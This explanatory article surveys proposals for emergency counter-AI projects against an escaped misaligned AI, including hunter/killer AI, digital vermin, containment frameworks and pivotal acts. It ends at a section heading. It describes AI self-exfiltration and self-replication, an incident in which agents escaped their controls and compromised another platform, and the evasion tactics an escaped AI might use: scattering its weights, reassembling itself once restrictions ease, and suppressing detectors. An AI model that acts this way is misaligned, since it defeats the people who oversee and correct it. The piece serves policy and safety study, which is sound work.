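# Emergency multinational projects to build a counter-AI after a misaligned AI escapes

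## What an emergency counter-AI project would be

An emergency counter-AI project is a proposed response to an escaped AI that nobody can simply switch off. An escaped AI, which most of the literature calls a "rogue AI", acts against human interests and runs outside the control of its developers and of any government. Several states would pool money, computers and experts to create a counter-AI, a new system or an adapted existing one meant to find, contain or destroy the escaped AI. They would run the work as a crash program, with exceptional funds, authority and priority, to finish as fast as possible.

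The idea comes from recent literature on what to do once prevention has failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) dates most of the directly relevant work to the preceding year, and using one AI to hunt another is only a minor theme in that work.

### The scenario

A company might discover copies of one of its models running on machines it does not own. A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough compute (chips and time on them) can run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights of the leading openly released models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI, but a few can then run it. A model can therefore escape by copying its weights and finding a modest amount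 of hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports tests from May 2026 in which AI models broke into other machines and set up working copies of themselves, which could then do the same. Defenders would have to disable every copy to stop such a model.

When the company turns off its own data center, copies of the AI elsewhere keep running. Axios wrote in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that there is "no single plug to pull". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a hopeful case, in which the copies are in a few data centers that authorities can locate and shut down. In the worse case, they run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and tracking them down could be effectively impossible. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that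 spreads beyond one data center will probably involve scattered copies or several cooperating systems, so closing two or three sites is unlikely to be enough. Before that, there may be a short period, which Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has escaped but still relies on identifiable machines. A project that takes weeks to staff would miss this window. It would face a situation closer to the RAND exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential*, in which uncontrolled agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure.

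### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science published that February, defines "loss of control" as cases in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which covers any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. The stricter definition suits this subject better, since no group of governments would start an emergency project over a system that was merely unpredictable.

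Even the strict definition of loss of control includes cases that a counter-AI could not address. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions bit by bit until oversight becomes impractical, so there is no escaped system to counter. A counter-AI makes sense only against active loss of control, where a system works to get around human oversight. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". If recovery is impossible, a response plan is pointless, and only earlier hardening of infrastructure could have helped. A counter-AI project could therefore help only if recovery is still possible, and the governments launching one might not know whether it is.

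The escaped system in this scenario is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a model toward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good training. In one experiment showing the second problem, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A counter-AI would go through the same kind of training, but more hurriedly. If it also proved misaligned or uncontrollable, the world would have a second misaligned system to deal with.

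Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgment predates both the copying tests of May and an incident, recounted by Axios, in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

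### Why switching things off might not be enough

Governments would first try to contain the escaped AI, stopping its spread and actions by cutting off the computers, networks or power it needs. Gruetzemacher ranks these measures by severity. The mildest go no further than isolating a single facility. More severe measures close whole computing clusters and split up networks, and the most severe shut down power and production, which could harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water.

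Threat neutralization means permanently removing the escaped AI, which containment leaves in existence, so that authorities can safely restore what they turned off. Gruetzemacher argues that restoring service without it would only return authorities to where they started. In one of the paper's examples, an AI has split its weights among thousands of household devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when reports suggest that restrictions are easing. Authorities could keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they would unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence may not work either, because it requires an adversary that weighs punishment and changes course, and a self-preserving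 AI with its own copies, compute and energy may do neither.

A counter-AI is meant to fill this gap by going after the copies wherever they are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the policy research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers such systems as a way to hold back or eradicate an AI that is still spreading. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful afterward, for neutralizing the escaped AI, because they cannot quickly cut off what it depends on.

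The disagreement affects how long the builders have. If a shutdown is containing the escaped AI, they have as long as society can endure the shutdown, though a broad shutdown would also take away networks and data centers they would want to use. If the counter-AI is itself supposed to do the containing, the escaped AI can spread freely until the counter-AI is ready.

### Three kinds of counter-AI

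The least ambitious kind is a narrow tool that might do one job, such as recognizing the escaped model's traffic or tracing the machines that host it, and leave the decisions to people. Vermeer uses "tool AI" for narrow models whose agency designers have removed or restricted. Vermeer also includes digital vermin in this category. These are hypothetical self-copying programs that would compete with the escaped AI for computing resources without having to defeat it directly. Programs that spread and modify themselves don't fit the word "tool" well, and a government that approved one because of the label could misjudge what it was releasing.

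A more far-reaching option is an autonomous hunter, such as Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, which would spread through networks, find copies of the escaped AI and remove them. It would have to break into machines and respond to countermoves without waiting for instructions. Vermeer doubts that it could be strong enough to do this and still remain under control.

The most ambitious kind of counter-AI is a general system about as capable as the escaped one, or more capable. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for this kind, reasoning that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves would want help that was smarter too. An escaped AI might run mass persuasion campaigns, coordinate millions of computer viruses or help to design a bioweapon, and a program that only deletes files would be little use against most of these threats.

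Unlike a tracing tool, a general system might give whoever runs it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could stop them. In AI safety writing, a pivotal act is a single action, usually taken with the help of a powerful aligned AI, that ends the danger from misaligned AI. A pivotal process achieves the same result through many actors and institutions, without any one of them imposing it. A multinational project could become either, depending on who controls the system at the end.

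The kind of counter-AI a government would need depends on what escaped. Gruetzemacher distinguishes a swarm of modest agents, which is hard to eradicate because there are so many, from a highly capable system that has entrenched itself in critical infrastructure and prepares for each countermeasure. Good detection tools and patient cleaning might wear down the swarm. They probably would not work against the entrenched system, and the pressure to build something more autonomous would be strongest in that case.

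### A new model or an adapted one

Governments could train a new model from scratch or adapt an existing one. Adapting a model means training it further on the task and adding the software and permissions the job requires. This takes far less compute than training a new frontier model, so a project with only days or weeks would almost have to adapt an existing one.

The drawback is that the adapted model starts with the abilities of the model it was built from, along with any hidden faults. If the escaped AI was the most capable model in existence, every other available model is weaker. The escaped AI's developer may still have its original weights, because escape by copying leaves them in place, but using them would mean relying on a system already known to be misaligned to hunt a copy of itself.

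A new model could, in principle, avoid the fault that caused the escape if someone understood that fault. It would also need one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. This makes it easier for a government to requisition, but the project would have trouble getting enough of it if containment efforts had just closed those data centers.

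### How this differs from a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI

Proposals for large public AI projects usually borrow the name of either the Manhattan Project or CERN. The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, stands for a single command, secrecy and speed, while CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, stands for a treaty among states, shared ownership and openness.

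Most proposals for multinational AI projects are for peacetime. They aim to reach advanced AI before a rival does, or to make AI safe before anything escapes. A 2023 essay in Salon, for instance, called for an international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to work out how to build safe AI before anyone creates a system that matches humans at every cognitive task. If such a project gets stuck, it can in principle pause. An emergency project starts after an AI has escaped, and that AI may be monitoring the project's communications, so the openness of the CERN model fits poorly. Bengio wanted defensive research kept confidential because an AI with internet access could study any published defense and plan around it.

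*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an international AI institute to a collaboration of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold together any more than one of them could alone. Cooperation supplies money and legitimacy, but not the missing science of how to build AI safely. This objection to peacetime projects applies with more force in an emergency, because peacetime researchers might at least have years to develop that science.

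The closest thing to a published proposal falls between the two types. Bengio's essay describes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, with mostly public funding and a multilateral umbrella organization. Their only mission would be to build safe AIs to defend against rogue ones. The laboratories would share results with one another, and their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one of them produced a rogue AI by accident, the others would have comparably strong systems to use against it. The network would serve the same purpose as an emergency project, but Bengio wanted the laboratories at work before any escape. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that governments should not wait for a crisis. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* likewise urges governments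 to prepare dedicated teams and put resources in place beforehand.

Vermeer assumes that, without that preparation, a crisis would leave no time to begin lengthy coordination with partners, and so examines only measures that the United States could take alone at short notice. Vermeer concludes that these are unlikely to be enough. A multinational project is therefore hardest to defend if it starts only after an escape.

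### What the evidence has to answer

No known published plan describes such a project in full. Vermeer sketches what a counter-AI might do but not who would govern it. Bengio describes governance, but for laboratories that have time to work. Gruetzemacher's framework lists "countermeasure AI" among its mildest responses, while a footnote puts tool AI one level higher and outside the paper's scope, which suggests the concept is still unsettled. Evidence about such a project therefore has to come from work on its parts, and it has to answer four questions.

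To work, a counter-AI would have to find hidden copies of the escaped AI and beat a system that adapts, without wrecking the machines that people depend on.

Whether the counter-AI would be ready in time depends on how much of it existed beforehand, how fast the escaped AI spreads and grows stronger, and how long containment holds.

Someone must have the authority to start and stop the project, and to release the counter-AI into computers in countries that never agreed to it. Wider consent takes longer to obtain, but a project that skips it may lose the cooperation it needs from other countries.

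The project could create a second misaligned system. Vermeer warns that a counter-AI could become "a secondary problem", and Bengio, who argues for defensive AI, concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a system with guaranteed safety. The more capable and independent the counter-AI has to be, the worse that failure would be, and its builders would have the least opportunity to check for misalignment in an emergency.

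## Technical studies of AI built to hunt an escaped AI

Most of the published thinking on how a counter-AI might work is in two papers, Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 and Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026. Neither reports an experiment. Vermeer takes several extreme responses to an escaped AI and lists what would have to be true for each to succeed. Gruetzemacher asks where the AI tools among those responses would fit in an organized response. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the RAND paper and took the idea of an AI hunter from it, so the two papers are not fully independent.

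### What Vermeer set out to test

Vermeer said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people who discuss AI catastrophes often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. The RAND paper checks three such options for the United States: exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI tools against the escaped AI.

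Vermeer assumes that the escaped AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that someone has already established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. Such an AI might be deeply integrated with important systems, able to act in the physical world as well as online, and able to keep running without human maintenance. The second assumption avoids a major difficulty, because in a real crisis governments might argue for days about whether the danger was real, and the builders of a counter-AI could hardly start until someone had worked out what they were hunting.

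The paper covers only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. This leaves out cutting power to particular data centers, splitting networks into segments, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. Vermeer thinks these measures would probably be critical in a real response. Early on, Vermeer also ruled out microwave weapons and physical attacks on power or computing infrastructure because they looked too hard to scale up worldwide.

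Vermeer does not assess a multinational project. The paper comes closest to the subject in its conclusions, which say that planning with partners before a crisis could make other responses available. Its examples are fast local, regional and national actions coordinated across borders, and do not include a jointly built AI.

### Digital vermin

Edward Geist, Vermeer's colleague at RAND, came up with the idea of digital vermin. He imagined digital organisms that lived in a simulation until they "went feral" and jumped into real computers. Vermeer proposes releasing such organisms deliberately, as a weapon against an escaped AI.

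In this analogy from ecology, the world's computers are a habitat with a limited supply of processing power, and the escaped AI is a new species taking it over. Defenders could respond by releasing vermin, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the processors on pointless calculations. Vermeer compares this to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The vermin would not need to recognize the escaped AI, and they would not remove it, but they would leave it with less processing power.

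The vermin would need at least these characteristics, the third of which is desirable rather than essential:

1. They can break into new systems, stay there and run their own processes.
2. They can modify themselves well enough to settle in unfamiliar machines and compete with the escaped AI.
3. They contain a kill switch, so that people can halt or remove them after the crisis.

Vermeer considers the first characteristic achievable because an AI that had spread around the world would presumably have the same ability, proving it possible. This became more plausible after Air and colleagues observed an openly released model copy itself across four machines on three continents. However, an escaped AI could also repair the weaknesses it had used to get in. Vermeer concedes in a footnote to the RAND paper that the vermin would fail against machines the AI had "inoculated" in this way.

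The second characteristic is more doubtful, because a sufficiently capable AI might learn to remove the vermin faster than they could change. Even successful vermin would only hold back running copies of the AI. A copy stored on a disk uses no processing power, so the vermin could fill the machine and leave the stored copy intact.

Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional because stopping the escaped AI might matter more than cleaning up afterward, and because the escaped AI might find the switch and use it. The paper does not mention that self-rewriting programs will sometimes break their own kill switch by chance, and that those copies would survive when somebody used it. A government that released vermin might have to live with some of them for years, including on machines that the escaped AI had never touched.

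### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would enter a machine, look for the escaped AI, disable or delete whatever it found, and move on to other machines. People have released programs to remove other programs, but those targets were far simpler than an AI that could study the hunter and change its own behavior.

Vermeer gives three minimum requirements for the hunter. It must be able to break into systems and stay there, as the vermin must. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent that also has significant computing resources. It must also stay under human control or be effectively aligned with humans.

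The US military is already trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents described by Biddle (2026) in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. There is much less evidence that defensive AI can keep pace with autonomous attackers. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research, found that the literature does not yet show defensive systems doing this under comparable conditions. An AI built to hunt an escaped AI might still succeed, but the most important part of its job lacks experimental support.

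The main difficulty is that the second and third requirements may be incompatible. The escaped AI acts without approval, so it can copy itself elsewhere while the hunter waits for a person to approve each move, and it can hide in any networks the hunter must stay out of. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could compete without the independence its opponent presumably has. Gruetzemacher agrees that an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunted. Governments that released such a hunter would be relying on a second system much like the first to behave differently.

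Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI, a second system meant to keep the hunter within limits. This may not help much, because a guardrail strict enough to control the hunter could also restrict it so much that the escaped AI wins.

The conflict between control and effectiveness is probably a matter of degree, because some restrictions would hinder a hunter more than others. A short list of forbidden targets, such as hospital equipment, would hardly slow it down, while requiring human approval for every deletion might make it useless. A hunter that could delete files freely but not modify itself would fall somewhere in between. Nobody has measured how much each kind of restriction would reduce a hunter's effectiveness, so the claim that control and effectiveness are incompatible is still a plausible guess.

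The third requirement also offers alternatives. A reliably aligned hunter could act as freely as its target and still stop when the work was done, so the conflict is between effectiveness and external control. Anyone who relied on alignment would have to be confident in it before releasing the hunter, because they would have given up most of their means of correcting it later. They would also have to make that judgment soon after another developer's system had turned out to be misaligned.

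### The compute advantage

Governments could reserve whole data centers for the hunter, whereas Vermeer expects the escaped AI to steal computing power from scattered devices, breaking through their defenses to get it. If this advantage in computing power were large enough, a restrained hunter might still beat an unrestrained opponent.

This depends on Vermeer's stated assumption that capability is closely tied to available compute. That is probably true for parts of the job. With more compute, a hunter could run more copies at once, spend longer analyzing each suspicious machine and rehearse many more times against captured copies of its target. But more compute would not let the hunter search a laptop that is switched off, and it might do little to help find weights that an AI has divided among thousands of household devices, as in Gruetzemacher's example, unless the hunter can get access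 to those devices. If the escaped model is much better than the hunter at inventing new methods, running the hunter many more times may mostly produce the same mistakes.

The compute advantage is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the RAND paper. An AI that is deeply integrated with important systems and needs no human maintenance might control its own data centers. Vermeer even assumes an opponent with significant computing resources when listing the hunter's requirements. The advantage is most plausible soon after the escape, when the AI has only a few small footholds, but the hunter is also least likely to be ready then unless someone has prepared it in advance.

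If the hunter turned out to be misaligned, its compute would add to the danger. It would start with several data centers and permission to use them, while the escaped AI had to break into machines one after another.

### Nuclear pulses and internet shutdown

Vermeer concludes that AI tools appear relatively more likely to work than the other two options. The competition is weak.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends damaging voltages through wires and circuits below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would expose about 100,000 square kilometers to a pulse strong enough to cause damage. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere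 has to recover between them.

Even then, much of the equipment might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it too. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, the attack could leave it better off than the humans fighting it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

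An internet shutdown would be less violent but very hard to carry out. Vermeer looks at three approaches:

- **Routing.** Stopping the system that directs traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the large backbone providers, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is a more manageable target. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But copies of the directory stored elsewhere would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
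- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect equipment.

A small number of exchange points carry much of the world's internet traffic, so closing them would cause serious disruption. Satellites, domestic networks and the private links of large companies would still carry some of it. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically shut down the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Even a successful shutdown would leave the escaped AI in place, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

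AI tools would do less damage to infrastructure than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown, and a hunter AI could remove the escaped AI as well as slow it. Software that copies itself also avoids some of the physical difficulty of reaching many locations, because nobody has to send a warhead or a technician to each one.

Still, the comparison is a little unfair to the older options. Analysts can count warheads, cables and exchange points, so they can quantify the defects of those plans. They can't do this for a hunter AI that doesn't exist, and it may look promising partly because nobody has had to work out the details. Vermeer calls the AI tools "highly speculative" and says most of the technical requirements for digital vermin cannot yet be determined. The tools could have unintended effects, escape control themselves, or contain weaknesses that the escaped AI could exploit.

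Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, since none looked sufficient alone. In the paper's example, AI tools would attack the escaped AI first, while the internet was still working. An internet shutdown would then limit the AI's ability to spread and coordinate, and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would be the last resort.

### Containment first, hunting second

Gruetzemacher's framework calls for a shutdown before the hunt begins. Where recovery is still possible, it distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases in which an AI is fighting back. In an accidental case, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, automatic circuit breakers can separate the systems and let people reset them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. An adversarial AI would adapt to a quick reset, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating deliberately, with approval from more senior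 officials at each step, and keeping every measure in place until someone has verified that it is safe to lift.

The framework sorts these measures into three classes:

| Class | When it applies | Measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident does not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, "countermeasure AI" |
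| 1 | The incident justifies significant restrictions | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international action |
| 2 | The incident justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects |

Authorities should move to a stronger class of measures when the incident's harm is roughly as large as the harm those measures would cause. By this rule, cutting off the power supply makes sense only when the alternative is about as bad as losing electricity.

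Containment attacks what Gruetzemacher calls survival dependencies: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power. Closing a data center stops every copy inside it at once, including copies nobody has found, whereas a hunter has to find and defeat each copy while the others can keep working. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks a hunter would be more useful for threat neutralization, once containment has succeeded. Digital vermin could help then too, since their competition for resources might reveal where the AI was hiding.

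Gruetzemacher does not rule out using these tools for containment. The case against this is strongest when the hunter still has to be built or has to spread from a few starting points. If governments had already installed one across major networks, it might act before officials could agree on a shutdown. But governments would have to trust it there for years before any emergency.

The framework is inconsistent about how serious a step releasing a counter-AI would be, since it puts "countermeasure AI" in Class 0 but Vermeer's tool AI in Class 1. Gruetzemacher may have two different kinds of system in mind, but the framework doesn't define countermeasure AI in a way that separates them.

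The choice of class would matter because it affects who has to approve the release. Class 0 covers local measures that disrupt at most one facility, which would include a detection program running inside a developer's own data center but not a hunter that broke into computers around the world. If officials treated the hunter as Class 0, they could release it on less authority than they would need to shut down a group of data centers.

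### Building a hunter during a shutdown

If governments follow Gruetzemacher's sequence and contain the escaped AI before they have another AI to hunt it, the project gains time to build one. But Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could cause tremendous supply-chain shocks, and that the damage grows the longer neutralization takes.

The shutdown would also take away much of what the project needed. Without networks, teams in different countries could not easily exchange code or test results, and a finished hunter could not move between machines. Closing data centers would remove the compute that was supposed to give the hunter its advantage, and a general power cut would stop almost everything. A multinational project would suffer more than a national one, because engineers in one building can keep working without the internet, while partners on three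 continents would need communication links that they had set up beforehand and could keep secure.

Vermeer's order avoids many of these problems because the hunter would have working networks and full data centers. But the hunter must be ready before the shutdown begins, so this order is of little use to a crash program that starts after the escape.

Gruetzemacher notes that authorities might be able to restore power without losing containment if they kept networks disconnected, including consumer devices. Engineers could then build the hunter inside a few isolated data centers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly recommends, as a precaution, an air-gapped machine (one with no connection to outside networks) for studying rogue AI in realistic environments. During an emergency, the builders could use such a machine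 to test their hunter against a captured copy of its target.

Isolation would also help with secrecy. The Los Alamos researchers worry that developers train AI systems on the methods used to catch malicious behavior and on public debates about countering it, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. The escaped AI might well know about hunter/killer AI from Vermeer's paper or the coverage of it. It would be less likely to know how a particular hunter worked if the machines used to develop that hunter had never been on a network.

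The hunter might keep its compute advantage during a general shutdown, because the shutdown would also reduce the compute available to the escaped AI. One protected data center could be enough if almost all other computers were off. Authorities would have to choose it in advance, exempt it from the shutdown and make sure that the escaped AI was not already inside. The last task could be difficult, because a large data center is a likely place for such an AI to run.

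The builders would still have to get the hunter to its targets, and they could not carry it by hand to every computer in the world. Authorities could instead reconnect one small part of the network at a time, let the hunter search it, and continue only after people had checked the results. This approach is compatible with Gruetzemacher's proposal to restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

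Searching this way would make the hunter's job easier and could reduce the conflict between the hunter's autonomy and its operators' control. The hunter would work within a closed section of the network, against an AI that could not easily flee or call on other copies, so operators could more safely slow the hunter down and inspect what it did. Every check would prolong the shutdown, though, and there would be great pressure to restore service. If the hunter missed a dormant copy in one section, it could stay dormant until enough of the network was running again.

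## Arguments over whether a counter-AI is needed and could catch up

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher assume that people could still act effectively after an escape, for instance by closing data centers or checking a network one section at a time. Some writers think such measures would be hopeless against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. If those writers are right, a counter-AI might be the only option left, though it might come too late.

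### The case for an AI of comparable power

The argument needs four premises:

1. An AI can become far more capable than people.
2. People could not stop such an AI by themselves.
3. An AI of similar capability that worked for people could stop it.
4. People could build that second AI, and make it work for them, before the first one won.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, defends the first two premises in *AGI Ruin* (2022). For the first, he cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He takes this as a sign that AI ability need not stop at the human level. For the second, he imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that no longer depend on human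 infrastructure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

Go is a favorable example because a program can play itself millions of times under rules that never change. An AI designing microscopic machines would probably need laboratory experiments, which take time and might attract attention. The second premise is plausible for a sufficiently capable AI, but how soon any real system would reach that level is an open question.

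Bengio relies on the third premise when he argues that people facing a smarter enemy need smarter help. But equal ability would not guarantee a win. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* discusses a similar suggestion by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and gives two conditions for it to work. Developers would have to learn how to align the defensive AI reliably, and that AI would have to keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI. It might lose that advantage if attack is easier than defense, just as infecting people may be easier than curing them, or if making it safe also made it less capable.

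*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that if an attacker can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, strong defenses everywhere else don't matter. It calls this the "single domain theorem." If an AI has ten independent routes to a takeover and defenders block each with 95 percent reliability, the chance that they block all ten is only about 60 percent. Anyone searching for hidden copies of an AI has the same problem, because they have to find every copy.

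The second and fourth premises are also in tension. Yudkowsky thinks that losing to a very powerful AI could mean everyone on Earth dying within the same second, which would leave nobody to start a crash program. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent. The comparable-power argument therefore supports an emergency project only against an AI that is too strong for people to defeat unaided but slow enough to leave them time to build a counter-AI.

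### The case that people could manage without one

People own the chips, run the power stations and control the territory both are in. An escaped AI begins by using other people's machines, and police can walk into a building and unplug them. If governments can find and cut off most of the hardware it uses, they may not need to outthink it.

The AI might also be much weaker than a superintelligence. A patient and highly capable system would presumably hide until it was sure of winning, so an early, visible escape could mean that the system was neither. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives several reasons why an AI might act too soon. It might expect its developers to delete it, and so prefer a small chance of success to none. It might have a limited goal that doesn't require taking over the world, or it might be overconfident. In the same paper, the philosopher Toby Ord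 argues that a model that will be replaced in a few months can't wait for certainty.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, although its author acknowledges leaving out hedges and caveats for readability. By contrast, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together.

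However, running many AI workers takes a lot of compute. A million workers need enough chips to run all of them at once, or at least in turns, and governments can look for those chips. Controlling hardware is probably more useful against many ordinary agents than against a few brilliant ones, which could find ways to need less of it.

Ownership doesn't always give people practical control, either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that if an AI is part of the power grid, communications or the financial system, shutting it down could disrupt civilization. People might also fail to notice that a superintelligence had emerged. The case for doing without a counter-AI is therefore good if the escaped system is on rented servers and household computers, but much weaker if it has spent a year running services people need.

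### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

The best-known argument about using one AI to stop others concerns AIs that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If the leader builds only a weak, harmless system, that system won't stop the others from doing so. He concludes that the leader has to use its AI for a pivotal act, something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

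He then claims there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that no task is both easy enough for a harmless AI and important enough to end the danger. He argues that unless people already know how to do such a task, in which case they don't need the AI, they need one that can make plans they couldn't make themselves and whose effects they can't fully foresee. They also can't train it on a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs, because other people would notice.

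Yudkowsky's claim rests partly on his not knowing of any counterexample, which is weaker than a proof. It also does not rule out useful work against an escaped AI, because removing one known system is a smaller task than stopping everyone on Earth from building another. Engineers could test a detector for the escaped model by running it on machines known to be clean and machines known to be infected, but they could not test a worldwide hunt this way. Yudkowsky says that machines sent to find every GPU would have to operate in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. An AI sent to hunt through every network would have much the same problem.

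### Critch's objections and pivotal processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had criticized plans of this kind two months earlier, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He opposed the idea that the first laboratory with a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force.

Critch argued that a laboratory would do damage merely by planning to use AGI to attack its competitors. It would have to hire people willing to attack others, and outside groups would stop cooperating with it. Its own staff might stop trusting one another as the team grew. If it got a powerful system, it would be under pressure to act before competitors could react. Those competitors would know or guess the plan, so they would race harder and take more risks. The AGI carrying out the attack might also be deceptive or misaligned.

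He also thought the argument for such plans wrongly assumed that the laboratory had to do everything itself. The laboratory could show its system's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones to plan it. The tools he had in mind were devices such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, not a counter-AI, and he argued against having an AGI conduct the attack, citing its unpredictability.

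In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described how several institutions might reach the same result as one acting alone. His example was an "AI immune system" made of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose this system on the world, but a pivotal process for various states and companies to design and build the emitters and install them in their own jurisdictions. Critch thought the process would be safer because the change would come in pieces and alarm fewer people, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

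Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter doubted that the detector would be secure. Unlike a tic-tac-toe program, which can be almost impossible to hack, a rogue-AI detector would have to take in huge amounts of outside data and accept frequent software updates, each of which gives an attacker a way in. The escaped AI might only need to suppress the detector's alerts for a short time. A counter-AI has the same weakness, and whoever hacked it could use it to attack their own targets as well as to evade detection.

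Other critics said that Critch had listed the problems with unilateral action without showing that multilateral action was easier. One wrote that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Critch told another critic that judging only the acts ignored the harm that the intention does long before anyone acts. That critic still thought unilateral action was several orders of magnitude more likely to work, even allowing for how others would react.

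The critics were right that Critch hadn't made the comparison, but their own "orders of magnitude" was an impression with no calculation behind it. Another commenter asked what the successful laboratory would do the day after it burned the GPUs, when every government regarded it as an enemy and started rebuilding chip factories. To make the result last, the laboratory might need to defeat or replace those governments, and acting alone would then no longer look easy.

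### What changes once an AI has escaped

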